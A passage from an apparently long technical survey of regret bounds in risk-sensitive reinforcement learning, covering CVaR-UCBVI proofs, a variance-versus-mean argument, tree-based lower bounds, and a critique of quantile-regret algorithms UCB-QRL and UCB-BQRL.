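At any step, the width has three sources: the bonus that the algorithm subtracted there, the error from averaging V̂ with estimated instead of true probabilities, and the average width at the next step. The averaging error is awkward because V̂ and the estimated probabilities come from the same data, so the usual inequalities for independent samples don't apply to V̂. The proof therefore splits V̂ into V* and the difference V̂ − V*. V* doesn't depend on the data, and the bonus already covers the error in its average. For the difference, a cruder bound on each of the S probabilities shows that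 the error is at most 1/H of the average width at the next step, plus 2HSL/N. Altogether,

width at step h ≤ 2 · bonus + 2HSL/N + (1 + 1/H) · average width at step h + 1.

Applying this H times multiplies the bonuses by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than e. With ten steps, the factor is 2.59. If the error could instead inflate the next width by a fixed 10% at each step, the factor would be the same after ten steps but nearly 14,000 after a hundred.

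The averages in the lemma follow the true transition probabilities under the policy the agent plays. So if the width is large, the agent is likely to visit state-action pairs with large bonuses, and those visits increase N and shrink the bonuses.

The last step is to sum the bonuses over all HK time steps. Because there are SA state-action pairs, the 1/√N terms sum to order √(SA · HK), by the same reasoning as for the arms of a bandit. Dividing this by tau gives the leading term of the Hoeffding bound. The 2HSL/N terms sum to order S²AH, with no power of K.

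### One variance instead of H

With the Bernstein bonus, as in UCBVI, the leading term of the bound depends on the sum of the variances. The law of total variance implies that the variances can't all be close to 1. If they were, they would add up to about HK, and the bound would be no better than with the Hoeffding bonus.

The most rewarding path on the frozen lake succeeds with probability 0.729, which is what three icy steps with a slip probability of 0.1 each would give. Rescale its reward to 1 and start with a budget of 1, so that the final shortfall is 1 after a fall and 0 otherwise. The expected shortfall is 0.271 at the start, 0.19 after one safe step, 0.1 after two and 0 after three. A fall at any point raises it to 1. The variance at each step is 0.1 × 0.9 times the squared difference between the two possible next values:

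| Icy step | Next values | Variance | Chance of reaching the step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 0.19 | 0.059 | 1 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 1 or 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.9 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 1 or 0 | 0.090 | 0.81 | 0.073 |

The contributions add up to exactly the variance of the final shortfall, 0.271 × 0.729 ≈ 0.198. As in UCBVI, the variances add because the changes from one step to the next are uncorrelated.

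Wang and colleagues show that the argument works for the shortfall as long as the value function keeps track of the budget. The final shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1, however many steps the episode has. The variances then add up to at most about K instead of HK, and

CVaR regret ≤ (10e/tau) · √(SAK) · L + lower-order terms,

where the lower-order terms are of order (SAH·K^(1/4) + S²AH)/tau, up to logarithms. The K^(1/4) part comes from the gap term in the bonus and from replacing the estimated variances with true ones. At tau = 1 the leading term matches the best possible rate for the expected return. For small tau, a bound of 1 on the variance is loose, and a bound closer to tau would remove a factor of 1/√tau, which Wang and colleagues achieved for continuous returns and Chen for all returns.

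The lower-order terms are a serious limitation in practice. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term dominates only when K exceeds both S²A²H⁴ and S³AH². With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the larger of these is 64 million episodes. The constants in the proof make this limitation much worse. With tau = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the Bernstein bound in this example exceeds K, the largest possible regret, until K reaches about 14 trillion. The Hoeffding bound falls below K at about 70 billion episodes and remains the smaller of the two until K is above 10^19. These figures describe what the proofs guarantee, not how the algorithms perform. The regret bound for the Bernstein version of UCBVI has a similar weakness, yet that version performed best in the experiments of Drago and colleagues.

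### A lower bound from a tree

Wang and colleagues turn an MDP into a very large bandit to show how much room for improvement is left. The states form a tree in which every action leads to a different branch. The agent starts at the root and moves down one level per step. It receives a reward only when it acts at a leaf, and that reward is 0 or 1 with probabilities that depend on the leaf and the action.

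No two sequences of actions end with the same leaf and action, and the result of one sequence reveals nothing about the others. The problem is therefore a bandit with A^H arms. The tree has

S = 1 + A + A² + … + A^(H−1) = (A^H − 1)/(A − 1)

states, so A^H − 1 = S(A − 1). Putting A^H in place of A in the bandit lower bound gives

expected CVaR regret ≥ (1/(24e)) · √( S(A − 1)K / tau ).

With four actions and three steps, for example, the tree has 21 states and 64 sequences, so S(A − 1) = 21 × 3 = 63, one less than the number of sequences. With tau = 0.05 and K = 100,000, the lower bound is 172. As in the bandit, the proof requires a larger K than the printed condition does, and S(A − 1)/tau episodes are sufficient.

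This example also doesn't match the setting of the upper bounds. In the tree, the agent's moves are certain and only the rewards are unknown, but CVaR-UCBVI assumes that the learner knows the reward distributions. A learner with that knowledge could work out the best sequence without playing any episodes. To fix this, the final action can lead at random to one of two extra states, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, instead of giving a random reward itself. The rewards are then known and the transition probabilities unknown. This adds only two states and one step, so the order of the bound stays the same.

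The table compares the leading terms for normalised returns, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column gives their sizes relative to the Bernstein bound when S = 20, H = 10 and tau = 0.05.

| Result | Leading term | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | (1/tau)·√(S³AHK) | 63 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Hoeffding | (1/tau)·√(SAHK) | 3.2 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein | (1/tau)·√(SAK) | 1 |
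| Lower bound | √(SAK/tau) | 0.22 |

The lower bound has no factor of H because the total return lies between 0 and 1, however long the episode is. The Bernstein bound therefore matches the lower bound's dependence on S, A, H and K, and differs from it only by a factor of 1/√tau.

### Rounding the rewards

Wang and colleagues round each reward up to a multiple of a grid width eta, as in planning, to keep the number of budgets finite. The agent still acts in the real environment and receives the real rewards, but it subtracts the rounded rewards from its budget.

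Wang and colleagues bound the regret that rounding adds by comparing the real MDP with the rounded one. Rounding up never lowers a return, so the best CVaR in the rounded MDP is at least the best CVaR in the real one. Proving this takes some care, because a policy in the rounded MDP sees only the rounded rewards. They let the policy draw a random exact reward consistent with the rounded one and act on that, a detail they say Bastani and colleagues had glossed over. In the other direction, the agent's policy has a return in the real MDP at most H·eta lower than in the rounded one. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting loss of CVaR by H·eta/tau per episode, so rounding adds at most KH·eta/tau to the regret.

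Rounded returns can also exceed 1, by up to H·eta, which violates the assumption behind the regret theorem. Chen shows that the proof still holds. It only requires every shortfall to lie between 0 and 1, which remains true because the starting budget is at most 1 and rewards are never negative.

Planning takes time proportional to S²AH/eta² per episode, so a finer grid reduces the regret but makes the algorithm slower:

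| Grid width | Extra regret | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√K | H√K/tau | S²AHK² |
| √(SA/K)/H | √(SAK)/tau | SH³K² |
| 1/K | H/tau | S²AHK³ |

With the width of 1/√K that Wang and colleagues choose in their main text, the extra regret is H√K/tau. This grows with K as fast as the leading term and is larger than it when H is above √(SA), although they describe it as lower order. The width of 1/K in their appendix makes the extra regret negligible but multiplies the running time by K. The width in the middle row keeps the extra regret at the same order as the leading term.

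Setting eta = 1/√K is less of a problem than the table suggests, because the tighter bound from planning, a loss of at most H·eta per episode, also applies here. The extra regret over K episodes is then at most H√K, which is smaller than the leading term whenever H is below √(SA)/tau. With 20 states, 4 actions and tau = 0.05, this holds for episodes of up to 178 steps.

Even so, planning takes a lot of computation. With the same 20 states and 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, a width of 1/√K gives 1,000 budget levels, and each planning pass takes about 16 billion operations. Wang and colleagues note that the learner can save time by replanning only after it has collected enough new observations. If each state-action pair has a fixed reward, the algorithm doesn't have to average over possible rewards, so a pass is faster by a factor of 1/eta and takes about 16 million operations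 in this example.

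## Does the best known dependence on tau require continuous returns?

The best known dependence on tau, 1/√tau, does not require continuous returns. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proved this rate for CVaR-UCBVI, but only for continuous returns. In August 2026, Chen proved it for any distribution of returns between 0 and 1, without changing the algorithm or its Bernstein bonus.

The result closes the gap of a factor of 1/√tau between the upper bound of order √(SAK)/tau and the lower bound of order √(SAK/tau). These bounds are on CVaR regret, with the total return scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

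### Where the extra factor came from

Let b̂ be the budget that the algorithm chooses for an episode, and let Y = (b̂ − X)+ be the shortfall at the end. Let Q be the sum of the variances of Y over all K episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total-variance argument gives

CVaR regret ≤ (1/tau) · √(SA · Q) + lower-order terms.

The general bound from 2023 allows each variance to be as large as 1, so Q is at most K. If every variance were at most tau, Q would be at most K·tau, and the leading term would be √(SAK/tau), which has the same order as the lower bound.

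As in the one-step problem, the variance would be at most tau if b̂ were the tau-quantile of the return, but it can be much larger at other thresholds. The algorithm chooses b̂ using its own estimates, so b̂ may be far from the quantile.

### Assuming a minimum density

To keep b̂ near the quantile, Wang and colleagues assume that every policy's return is continuous, with a probability density of at least some positive number p_min. Their proof uses this assumption at every point between 0 and 1.

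For the policy played in one episode, let q be the tau-quantile of its return, and let f(b) = b − E[(b − X)+]/tau be the expression in the CVaR formula. This function peaks at q, and its slope is 1 − P(X ≤ b)/tau. Because the density is at least p_min, the slope falls at a rate of at least p_min/tau, so f drops away from its peak at least as fast as a parabola:

f(q) − f(b̂) ≥ (p_min / (2·tau)) · (b̂ − q)².

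The algorithm doesn't know f, but maximises its own estimate, b − V̂(b)/tau. Since V̂ is pessimistic, this estimated curve is never below f, and b̂ is its highest point. At b̂ it exceeds f by W/tau, where W is the value-estimation width. So the peak of f is at most W/tau above f(b̂), and

(b̂ − q)² ≤ 2W/p_min.

If b̂ is close to q, the variance of Y is close to what it would be at q, and the proof concludes that

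variance of Y ≤ 2·tau + 4W/p_min.

For example, if tau = 0.05, p_min = 0.5 and W = 0.01, then b̂ is within 0.2 of the quantile and the variance is at most 0.18. The widths sum to order √(SAHK) over K episodes, which grows more slowly than K·tau. The regret is therefore at most 12e·√(SAK/tau)·L plus lower-order terms, where L = log(HSAK/δ). A small p_min increases only the lower-order terms.

The density assumption excludes many ordinary problems. If each state-action pair has a fixed reward, a tabular MDP has only finitely many possible returns, so no policy's return has a density. The problems in the lower-bound proof yield either 0 or 1, so the assumption excludes them too.

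Assuming that the return has a density of at least p_min also rules out policies with reliably high returns. Under this assumption, the return is below x with probability at least p_min·x, for any x between 0 and 1. Averaging the quantiles below tau shows that no policy's CVaR can exceed tau/(2·p_min) when tau is at most p_min. With tau = 0.05 and p_min = 0.5, the best possible CVaR is 0.05.

The algorithm uses rounding, and rounded returns are never continuous. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the returns are continuous before rounding, which adds a term of order √(SAHK·eta/p_min)/tau to the regret.

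### Why the quantile cannot be found in general

Any proof that locates the quantile needs some assumption of this kind. A fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has a lower median of 0, but its sample median is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This is true for any odd number of flips, so more data doesn't help.

Wang and colleagues prove that every method of estimating the median has this problem. For any method and any number of flips, there are coins for which the method is wrong with probability arbitrarily close to one half, or higher. Their proof compares two almost fair coins. For example, if one pays 1 with probability 0.5005 and the other with probability 0.4995, their medians are 1 and 0. After 1,000 flips, even the best rule for telling them apart is wrong about 49% of the time. With more flips, the same argument works for coins even closer to fair.

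However, as with the bandit arms earlier, if a learner that maximises CVaR confuses these two coins, its CVaR falls very little, since the coins' CVaRs at tau = 0.5 are 0.001 and 0. The 2023 paper therefore considered whether a proof could avoid identifying the quantile by splitting the regret, as in its bandit proof, into the bonuses and the error in the estimated CVaR of the policy played. It could not show that both parts had the right dependence on tau.

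### Bounding the average shortfall instead

Chen's proof never asks whether b̂ is near the quantile. It bounds the average of Y and uses that to bound the variance. The argument has three steps:

1. **The estimated shortfall is at most tau.** The algorithm could always choose a budget of 0. Rewards are never negative, so the return can't fall below 0, and the true expected shortfall at that budget is zero. The estimate V̂(0) is also zero, because V̂ is pessimistic and the algorithm never lets it go below zero. A budget of 0 therefore has an estimated CVaR of 0. Since b̂ has the highest estimated CVaR, b̂ − V̂(b̂)/tau ≥ 0, which means that V̂(b̂) ≤ tau·b̂ ≤ tau.
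2. **The true expected shortfall is at most tau + W.** By definition, W is the true expected shortfall of the policy played minus the estimate V̂(b̂).
3. **The variance is at most the mean.** Y lies between 0 and 1, so Y² ≤ Y. The variance of Y is at most E[Y²], which is at most E[Y].

Together, these steps give

variance of Y ≤ E[Y] ≤ tau + W.

With tau = 0.05 and W = 0.01, the variance is at most 0.06, compared with 0.18 from the density argument.

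The algorithm can choose a bad budget only if its estimates are badly wrong. Suppose it starts with a budget of 1 and plays a policy that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the true expected shortfall is 0.5. If tau = 0.05, the estimate must be at most 0.05, so W is at least 0.45. The sum of the widths is bounded, so errors this large can't happen often.

The argument might look circular, since the regret is itself bounded by the sum of the widths divided by tau. The proof avoids this by bounding that sum twice. It first replaces every bonus with its largest possible size, ignoring the variances. This gives a crude bound of order √(SAHK) + S²AH on the sum of the widths. Adding up the new inequality over all episodes then gives

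Q ≤ K·tau + order of (√(SAHK) + S²AH).

Putting this into the variance-based regret bound gives a leading term of √(SAK/tau). The crude bound on the widths affects only the lower-order terms.

### Returns with atoms

An atom at the budget b̂ is harmless because a return exactly equal to b̂ has no shortfall. Suppose a policy always returns 0.5 and b̂ is also 0.5. The return is at or below b̂ with probability 1, so a proof that bounds the variance of the shortfall Y by this probability gives a bound of 1. But Y is always zero, so its mean and variance are zero.

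Chen also checks the inequality on a reward that is 0 with probability tau and 1 otherwise, the case where every threshold b between 0 and 1 is equally good. The variance of Y is largest at b = 1, where Y is 1 with probability tau and 0 otherwise. Its mean is then tau and its variance is tau·(1 − tau). With tau = 0.05, the mean is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0475, so the inequality holds even at b = 1.

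The proof also works with rounded rewards. If 1/eta is a whole number, the grid of budgets includes 0, so the proof can still make the comparison with a budget of 0. For any fixed policy, the CVaR expression is piecewise linear in the budget and changes slope only at grid points, so searching the grid finds its maximum over budgets between 0 and 1. Rounding then adds at most KH·eta/tau, as before, with no condition on the returns.

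### The theorem

With probability at least 1 − δ, CVaR-UCBVI with the Bernstein bonus satisfies

CVaR regret ≤ 25L·√(SAK/tau) + (300/tau)·SAH·K^(1/4)·L² + (400/tau)·S²AH·L³.

The setting is the same as for the 2023 bounds, and the leading term matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. This term is smaller than in the Hoeffding version of the algorithm by a factor of √(H/tau), which is about 14 for H = 10 steps and tau = 0.05. The corresponding improvement for the expected return is only √H.

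The lower-order terms still contain 1/tau, so the theorem doesn't give the best rate when tau is very small compared with K. If tau shrinks as the number of episodes grows, these terms may never become negligible.

The proof implies a stronger result for problems where a good CVaR is achievable. Let c be the best CVaR of any policy. Because the algorithm is optimistic, its estimated CVaR is at least c, so the first step can use c in place of 0. This gives V̂(b̂) ≤ tau·(1 − c), and the leading term becomes 25L·√(SAK·(1 − c)/tau). If the best CVaR is 0.9, the leading term is about a third of its general value. *More Benefits of Being Distributional* (2024) similarly uses the inequality between variance and mean to prove that variance-based regret bounds imply smaller regret when the best policy's expected cost is low.

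### Other algorithms with variance-based bounds

The same argument applies to algorithms other than CVaR-UCBVI. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, show how to maximise CVaR by running an optimistic algorithm for expected reward on the augmented MDP. Suppose this algorithm has a "second-order" guarantee, meaning a regret bound that depends on variances:

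R ≤ √(C₁·Q) + C₂.

Here R bounds the sum of the widths, so the CVaR regret is at most R/tau. C₁ and C₂ depend on the algorithm and the class of problems. With the density assumption, the proven bound on the CVaR regret is 4·√(C₁K/tau) plus lower-order terms that include 1/p_min.

Without that assumption, Chen's inequality gives Q ≤ K·tau + R. R now appears on both sides:

R ≤ √(C₁·(K·tau + R)) + C₂ ≤ √(C₁·K·tau) + (C₁ + R)/2 + C₂.

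The second inequality holds because √(C₁·R) is at most the average of C₁ and R. Solving for R and dividing by tau gives

CVaR regret ≤ 2·√(C₁K/tau) + (C₁ + 2C₂)/tau.

The leading constant is half the earlier one, and p_min no longer appears. The result requires the algorithm's estimates to be fully optimistic, with no allowance for small errors.

Some algorithms for non-tabular problems also have second-order guarantees. For example, the algorithm in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) fits a transition model by maximum likelihood and then plans optimistically with it.

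### How many episodes the bound needs

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term in Chen's theorem dominates the others when K exceeds both

S²A²H⁴/tau² and S³AH²/tau.

With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and tau = 0.05, these are 6.4 billion and 8 million episodes, so the leading term dominates only after 6.4 billion episodes. Reducing tau to 0.005 would raise this threshold to 640 billion.

To see what the theorem guarantees, we also need the constants. Dividing the leading term by K gives an average CVaR gap per episode of

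25L·√(SA/(tau·K)) = 707·L/√K.

With δ = 0.05, L is about 34 when K is in the tens of billions. The average gap then falls below 0.1 only after about 57 billion episodes. Including the lower-order terms makes the wait much longer:

| Guarantee | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Average gap below 0.1, counting only the leading term | 57 billion |
| Total regret below K, the largest possible value | 8 trillion |
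| Average gap below 0.1, counting all terms | 180 trillion |

At a thousand episodes per second, 180 trillion episodes would take more than 5,000 years.

These figures do not predict how long the algorithm takes to learn. The theorem covers every tabular MDP of this size, including the hardest, and its proof combines many inequalities, each somewhat loose. The leading term has a constant of 25L, or about 850 here, compared with about 0.015 in the lower bound. Regret scales the same way in both bounds, but the true worst-case regret could be tens of thousands of times smaller than the upper bound.

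Some of the slack comes from simplifying the formulas. In the proofs, the coefficients of K^(1/4) are of order (SAH)^(3/4) and S·A^(3/4)·H^(1/4), and both papers round them up to SAH. Keeping the original powers would lower the threshold from 6.4 billion episodes to 16 million.

Research on the expected return also suggests that such thresholds can reflect the proof more than the problem. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compare the thresholds of earlier algorithms when transition probabilities can change from step to step. The threshold is S³AH³ for UCBVI, or 4 million episodes in this example, and S⁶A⁴H²⁷ for UCB-Advantage, or more than 10^35. They prove that a modified version of MVP has no such threshold. Chen's theorem leaves open whether the same is possible for CVaR.

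A bound of this type can be far from actual performance, as the experiments of Drago and colleagues show. Their regret bound for UCBVI with a Bernstein bonus applies to the expected return, with rewards of up to 1 per step. For three states, three actions, ten steps and a million episodes, with δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.9 billion, although the regret cannot exceed 10 million. When they ran the algorithms on random problems of this size, even the Hoeffding version's regret had begun to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, and the Bernstein version did far better.

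## What regret is achievable for the quantile itself?

The Q-learning method of Hau and colleagues converges to a policy with the best quantile, but it has no regret rate. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues have since proposed two optimistic algorithms, each with a regret bound of order √K. The 2025 bound for UCB-QRL depends on a false lemma. The bound for UCB-BQRL, from August 2026, is valid, but it includes a term independent of K that becomes extremely large when some policy's return distribution comes close to a jump at tau.

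All the bounds below are on quantile regret. Both papers scale each step's reward to between 0 and 1, so the return can be as large as H. The learner knows the reward of every state and action, but not the transition probabilities, which may differ from step to step.

### UCB-QRL

Before each episode, UCB-QRL does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from its counts, separately for each step.
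2. It forms a confidence set of all the transition models close to this estimate. If the learner has taken an action N times in some state at some step, the absolute errors in the S next-state probabilities may add up to at most c·√(log(2SAHK/δ)/N). This sum is called the l1 distance.
3. It discards the models that violate a margin condition.
4. It finds the model and policy that together give the highest tau-quantile, and plays that policy.

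The true model is in the set with high probability. When it is, the quantile found in step 4 is at least as high as the best quantile achievable in the true model, so the algorithm is optimistic without adding an explicit bonus.

The margin condition requires each value that the remaining return can take (each atom) to have probability at least κ, for every step, state, action and policy. A finite MDP with fixed rewards always satisfies this for some positive κ, but κ is at most 1/2 whenever chance affects the return, and it can be far smaller. For example, if ten fair coin flips lead to 1,024 different returns, κ is at most 1/1,024.

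With probability at least 1 − 2δ, according to Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues,

quantile regret ≤ 2cH · (2/κ)^H · √(SAHK · log(2SAHK/δ)) + a term without the factor √(SA).

The factor (2/κ)^H appears because an error can be multiplied by 2/κ at every step in the proof. Even with κ = 1/2, this factor is about a million for ten steps, and the bound exceeds HK, the largest possible regret, until K is above a trillion.

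The abstract of the November 2025 preprint gives the exponent as H + 1, while the abstract of the version Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues published in May 2026 gives it as H. The difference is cosmetic because the term without √(SA) contains (2/κ)^(H+1) multiplied by a square root that is at most about κ, which cancels the extra factor.

The preprint also says the algorithm doesn't need to know κ, although step 3 uses it. When κ is unknown, the preprint suggests starting with a guess and lowering it if regret seems to grow linearly. But the learner can't observe its regret, because it doesn't know the best achievable quantile.

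### A large atom does not protect the quantile

The proof uses the fact that, under the margin condition, similar return distributions have similar quantiles. It measures similarity by the Wasserstein distance W, the average difference between the two distributions' quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1. By the lemma, if one distribution has an atom of size κ at its tau-quantile, the two tau-quantiles differ by at most 2W/κ.

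Two coins give a counterexample to the lemma. One pays 1 with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.501, and both pay 0 otherwise. At tau = 0.5 their quantiles are 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance between them is only 0.001 and every atom has probability at least 0.499, so by the lemma, the quantiles could differ by at most about 0.004.

The error is easy to find in the proof. Suppose the atom covers the levels from L to U, with U − L = κ and tau somewhere in between. There are two cases:

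- If the other distribution's tau-quantile is higher by d, its quantiles are higher by at least d at every level from tau to U, so W ≥ (U − tau)·d.
- If it is lower by d, the same argument below tau gives W ≥ (tau − L)·d.

The next step of the proof is that W ≥ κd/2, because at least one of U − tau and tau − L is at least κ/2. But the direction in which the quantile moves determines which of these lengths belongs in the bound, and it may be the shorter one. For the coin with probability 0.5, the atom at 0 covers the levels from 0 to 0.5. The quantile moves up, so the relevant length is U − tau, which is zero.

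The lemma is correct when tau is at least κ/2 away from both edges of the atom. The regret proof can't satisfy this condition, because it applies the lemma at every step and takes the worst case over all levels. If the return can take more than one value, some level lies exactly at the edge of an atom.

The regret bound is false as well. Take tau = 0.10 and policy A from the first section, which always returns 0.5. Policy C returns 0 with probability exactly 0.10 and 1 otherwise, so its 0.10-quantile is 0. The margin condition holds with κ = 0.09. However much data the learner collects, its confidence set includes models in which C returns 0 with probability slightly below 0.10, and in those models C's quantile is 1. Once UCB-QRL has learned A's return, it plays C in every episode and incurs regret of 0.5 each time. The preprint conjectures that the regret can be linear if the algorithm skips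 step 3. This example confirms the conjecture and shows that step 3 with a valid κ doesn't always prevent linear regret.

No other algorithm could achieve the bound either. Suppose there are two actions, one of which fails with probability 0.5 − ρ and the other with probability 0.5 + ρ. At tau = 0.5 their quantiles are 1 and 0. κ stays close to 0.5 however small ρ is, so the bound hardly changes. With two states, two steps, δ = 0.05 and 100 million episodes, the bound is about 13 million. But if ρ is one in a million, a learner can't tell the actions apart in that many episodes, so its expected regret is close to 50 million for at least one of the two ways of assigning the probabilities. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues later used these problems for their own lower bound. The published abstract states a bound of the same form, so if κ has the same meaning there, the examples contradict it too.

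The preprint also measures UCB-QRL's regret against the best policy that uses only the current state and step. This policy is not always optimal, although the preprint argues that it is. In the two-step example from the planning section, it has a quantile of 0.25, while a policy that remembers the first reward achieves 0.5. UCB-BQRL corrects this by allowing policies to use the whole history.

### Averaging just below the quantile

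UCB-BQRL plans with a smoothed objective, the lower-buffered quantile, which is the average of the quantiles at levels from tau − β to tau. With the widest possible buffer, β = tau, the objective averages all the quantiles below tau and so equals CVaR. As β shrinks towards zero, the objective approaches the quantile itself.

Policy B from the first section returns 0 with probability 0.06 and 1 otherwise. The table shows its buffered 0.10-quantile, and the estimate that a learner would get if it thought the failure probability was 0.07:

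| Buffer | True value | Estimate with a failure probability of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.75 |

A narrow buffer brings the objective closer to the true quantile of 1 but makes it more sensitive to errors. If two return distributions are a Wasserstein distance W apart, their buffered quantiles differ by at most W/β, because W adds up the differences between their quantiles over all levels, while the buffered quantile averages quantiles over a window of length β. This bound holds for all distributions, with no margin condition. For the two coins above, a buffer of 0.1 gives buffered medians of 0 and 0.01, which differ by exactly W/β.

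The buffer has to lie below tau to protect an optimistic learner from policies like C. Suppose the lowest plausible failure probability for C is 0.095. Without a buffer, the learner assigns C a quantile of 1. Within a buffer of width 0.04, C's quantile is 1 only at levels from 0.095 to 0.10, so its buffered value is 0.005/0.04 = 0.125, and the learner chooses A.

On the other side, the buffer can make a good policy look worse than it is, as the upper rows of the table show for B. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues measure how narrow the buffer must be to avoid this with the plateau width:

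ρ = the minimum, over all policies, of tau − P(return < the policy's tau-quantile).

For a single policy, this is the distance from tau down to the level where its quantile function last jumped. It is 0.04 for B and 0.10 for A, so ρ is 0.04 if these are the only policies. If β is at most ρ, each policy's quantile is constant across the buffer, so its buffered quantile equals the exact one. In a finite problem, ρ is positive and can't exceed tau.

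### The regret bound

The algorithm chooses the model in the confidence set and the policy that together maximise the buffered quantile. The regret in one episode is then at most twice the buffering gap plus the difference between the predicted and true buffered quantiles of the chosen policy. The buffering gap is the largest difference, over all policies, between the exact and buffered quantiles.

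Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues bound the prediction error by comparing two runs of the same policy, one in the chosen model and one in the real environment. The runs share their randomness so that they stay together for as long as possible. At each step they separate with a probability equal to half the l1 distance between the two sets of transition probabilities. If they separate when m steps remain, their returns differ by at most m. To bound the average difference between the returns, and therefore W, multiply each step's separation probability by the number of steps remaining and add up the results. Dividing this sum by β gives a bound on the error in the buffered quantile.

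This division happens only once, at the start of the episode, whereas the proof for UCB-QRL multiplies by 2/κ at every step. The exponential dependence on H disappears as a result. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

quantile regret ≤ 2 · (sum of the buffering gaps) + (c/β) · H² · √(SAK · log(2SAHK/δ)) + a smaller term,

where β is the buffer in the last episode.

A learner that doesn't know ρ must let the buffer shrink over time. The paper uses β = tau/log(e + k) after k episodes, so the algorithm starts by maximising CVaR and moves gradually towards the quantile. The bound becomes

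quantile regret ≤ 2H · exp(tau/ρ) + (c · log(e + K)/tau) · H² · √(SAK · log(2SAHK/δ)) + a smaller term.

The exponential term covers the episodes before the buffer falls to ρ. For tau = 0.10, the delay is:

| Plateau width ρ | Episodes until the buffer is at most ρ |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 22,024 |
| 0.005 | 485 million |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10^43 |

For a fixed problem, the exponential term doesn't grow with K, so the regret eventually grows like √K, up to logarithms. However, K may have to be impractically large before this happens.

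Much of this delay comes from the slow schedule. With β = tau/(1 + k)^(1/4) instead, the buffer would reach ρ after about (tau/ρ)^4 episodes. For tau = 0.10 and ρ = 0.005, that is 160,000 episodes instead of 485 million. But the other term would grow like K^(3/4), because it is divided by a buffer that shrinks faster.

The exponential term also comes from assuming the worst about each of those early episodes. Suppose ten fair coin flips are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that the return has 1,024 evenly spaced and equally likely values. At tau = 0.10, ρ is at most 0.0004, and exp(tau/ρ) is around 10^111. Yet a buffer of 0.05 lowers this policy's quantile only from about 0.10 to 0.075, because neighbouring quantiles are almost equal. If the buffering gap is at most proportional to β for every policy, a fixed buffer of order K^(−1/4) gives regret of order K^(3/4) without any delay. The plateau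 width therefore describes the problem well when the quantile function has a few large jumps, but is too pessimistic when the function rises in many small steps.

### How much regret is unavoidable?

Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues also give a lower bound, using a problem in which the agent first chooses among A actions. One action fails with probability tau − ρ and all the others fail with probability tau + ρ. The agent collects 1 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps if the action succeeds and nothing if it fails. The good action therefore has a tau-quantile of H − 1, while every other action has a quantile of 0, so each wrong choice adds H − 1 to the regret. The plateau width is exactly ρ.

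The theorem says that for any learner and any K above a multiple of A/ρ², there is a problem of this kind with

expected quantile regret ≥ constant · (H/ρ) · √(AK).

This can't be right for large K. The proof relies on the standard bandit result that the number of wrong choices times the gap between the arms is at least of order √(AK). In that result, the gap can depend on K. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) follows the usual procedure of setting the gap to a multiple of √(A/K), so the arms become harder to tell apart as K grows. It proves a lower bound of order √(AK) for a different criterion, the CVaR of the regret itself.

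In the quantile theorem, the gap stays at 2ρ however large K is, so an ordinary bandit algorithm that compares success rates makes only about A·log(K)/ρ² wrong choices. When K goes from a million to a trillion, that number doubles, while the claimed minimum grows a thousandfold.

The theorem is sound when K is around A/ρ². At that point (H/ρ)·√(AK) is about HK, so the regret is proportional to K. Regret never decreases, so for any larger K it is still at least of order HA/ρ². This weaker result is enough to confirm that, as the bandit example showed, no bound of order √K can hold for all tabular problems unless it depends on ρ or something similar.

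If the learner knows ρ, it can set the buffer to ρ from the start, which removes the exponential term. The remaining term is of order (H²/ρ)·√(SAK), which exceeds the printed lower bound by a factor of about H√S. The actual factor is about H·S, because the "universal constant" c in the confidence set must cover errors in all S probabilities at once, and so grows like √S for large S.

Correcting the lower bound widens the gap, since the upper bound still grows like √K when ρ is known and fixed. A learner that knows ρ should eventually stop making mistakes. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, about 2·log(2/δ)/ρ² returns from one policy are enough to make the error in the observed distribution less than ρ/2 everywhere. The observed quantile at level tau − ρ/2 is then exactly the true tau-quantile, because a return below the true tau-quantile has probability at most tau − ρ, and a return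 at or below it has probability at least tau. With ρ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 4,600 returns. A learner that checks after every episode needs an inequality that holds at all sample sizes at once, and *Sequential estimation of quantiles* (2019) provides one.

### Why ρ matters more than tau

Distinguishing a failure probability of tau − ρ from one of tau + ρ takes about tau(1 − tau)/ρ² samples. With tau fixed at 0.05, this is about 30 samples if ρ is 0.04 and 4.75 million if ρ is 0.0001. With ρ fixed at 0.005, the median (tau = 0.5) requires about 10,000 samples and the 0.05-quantile about 1,900.

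A smaller tau therefore makes the problem easier if ρ stays the same, because rare failures vary less from sample to sample. However, ρ can't be larger than tau. For CVaR, by contrast, the best possible worst-case regret grows like 1/√tau and doesn't depend on how the return distribution behaves near the quantile.

This makes the bounds hard to use, because a user can choose tau but not ρ, and computing ρ requires the transition probabilities that the learner is trying to discover. ρ is also a minimum over all policies, including clearly bad ones, so adding a single useless action to an MDP can make ρ much smaller and the exponential term much larger.

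### Confidence sets instead of Bernstein bonuses

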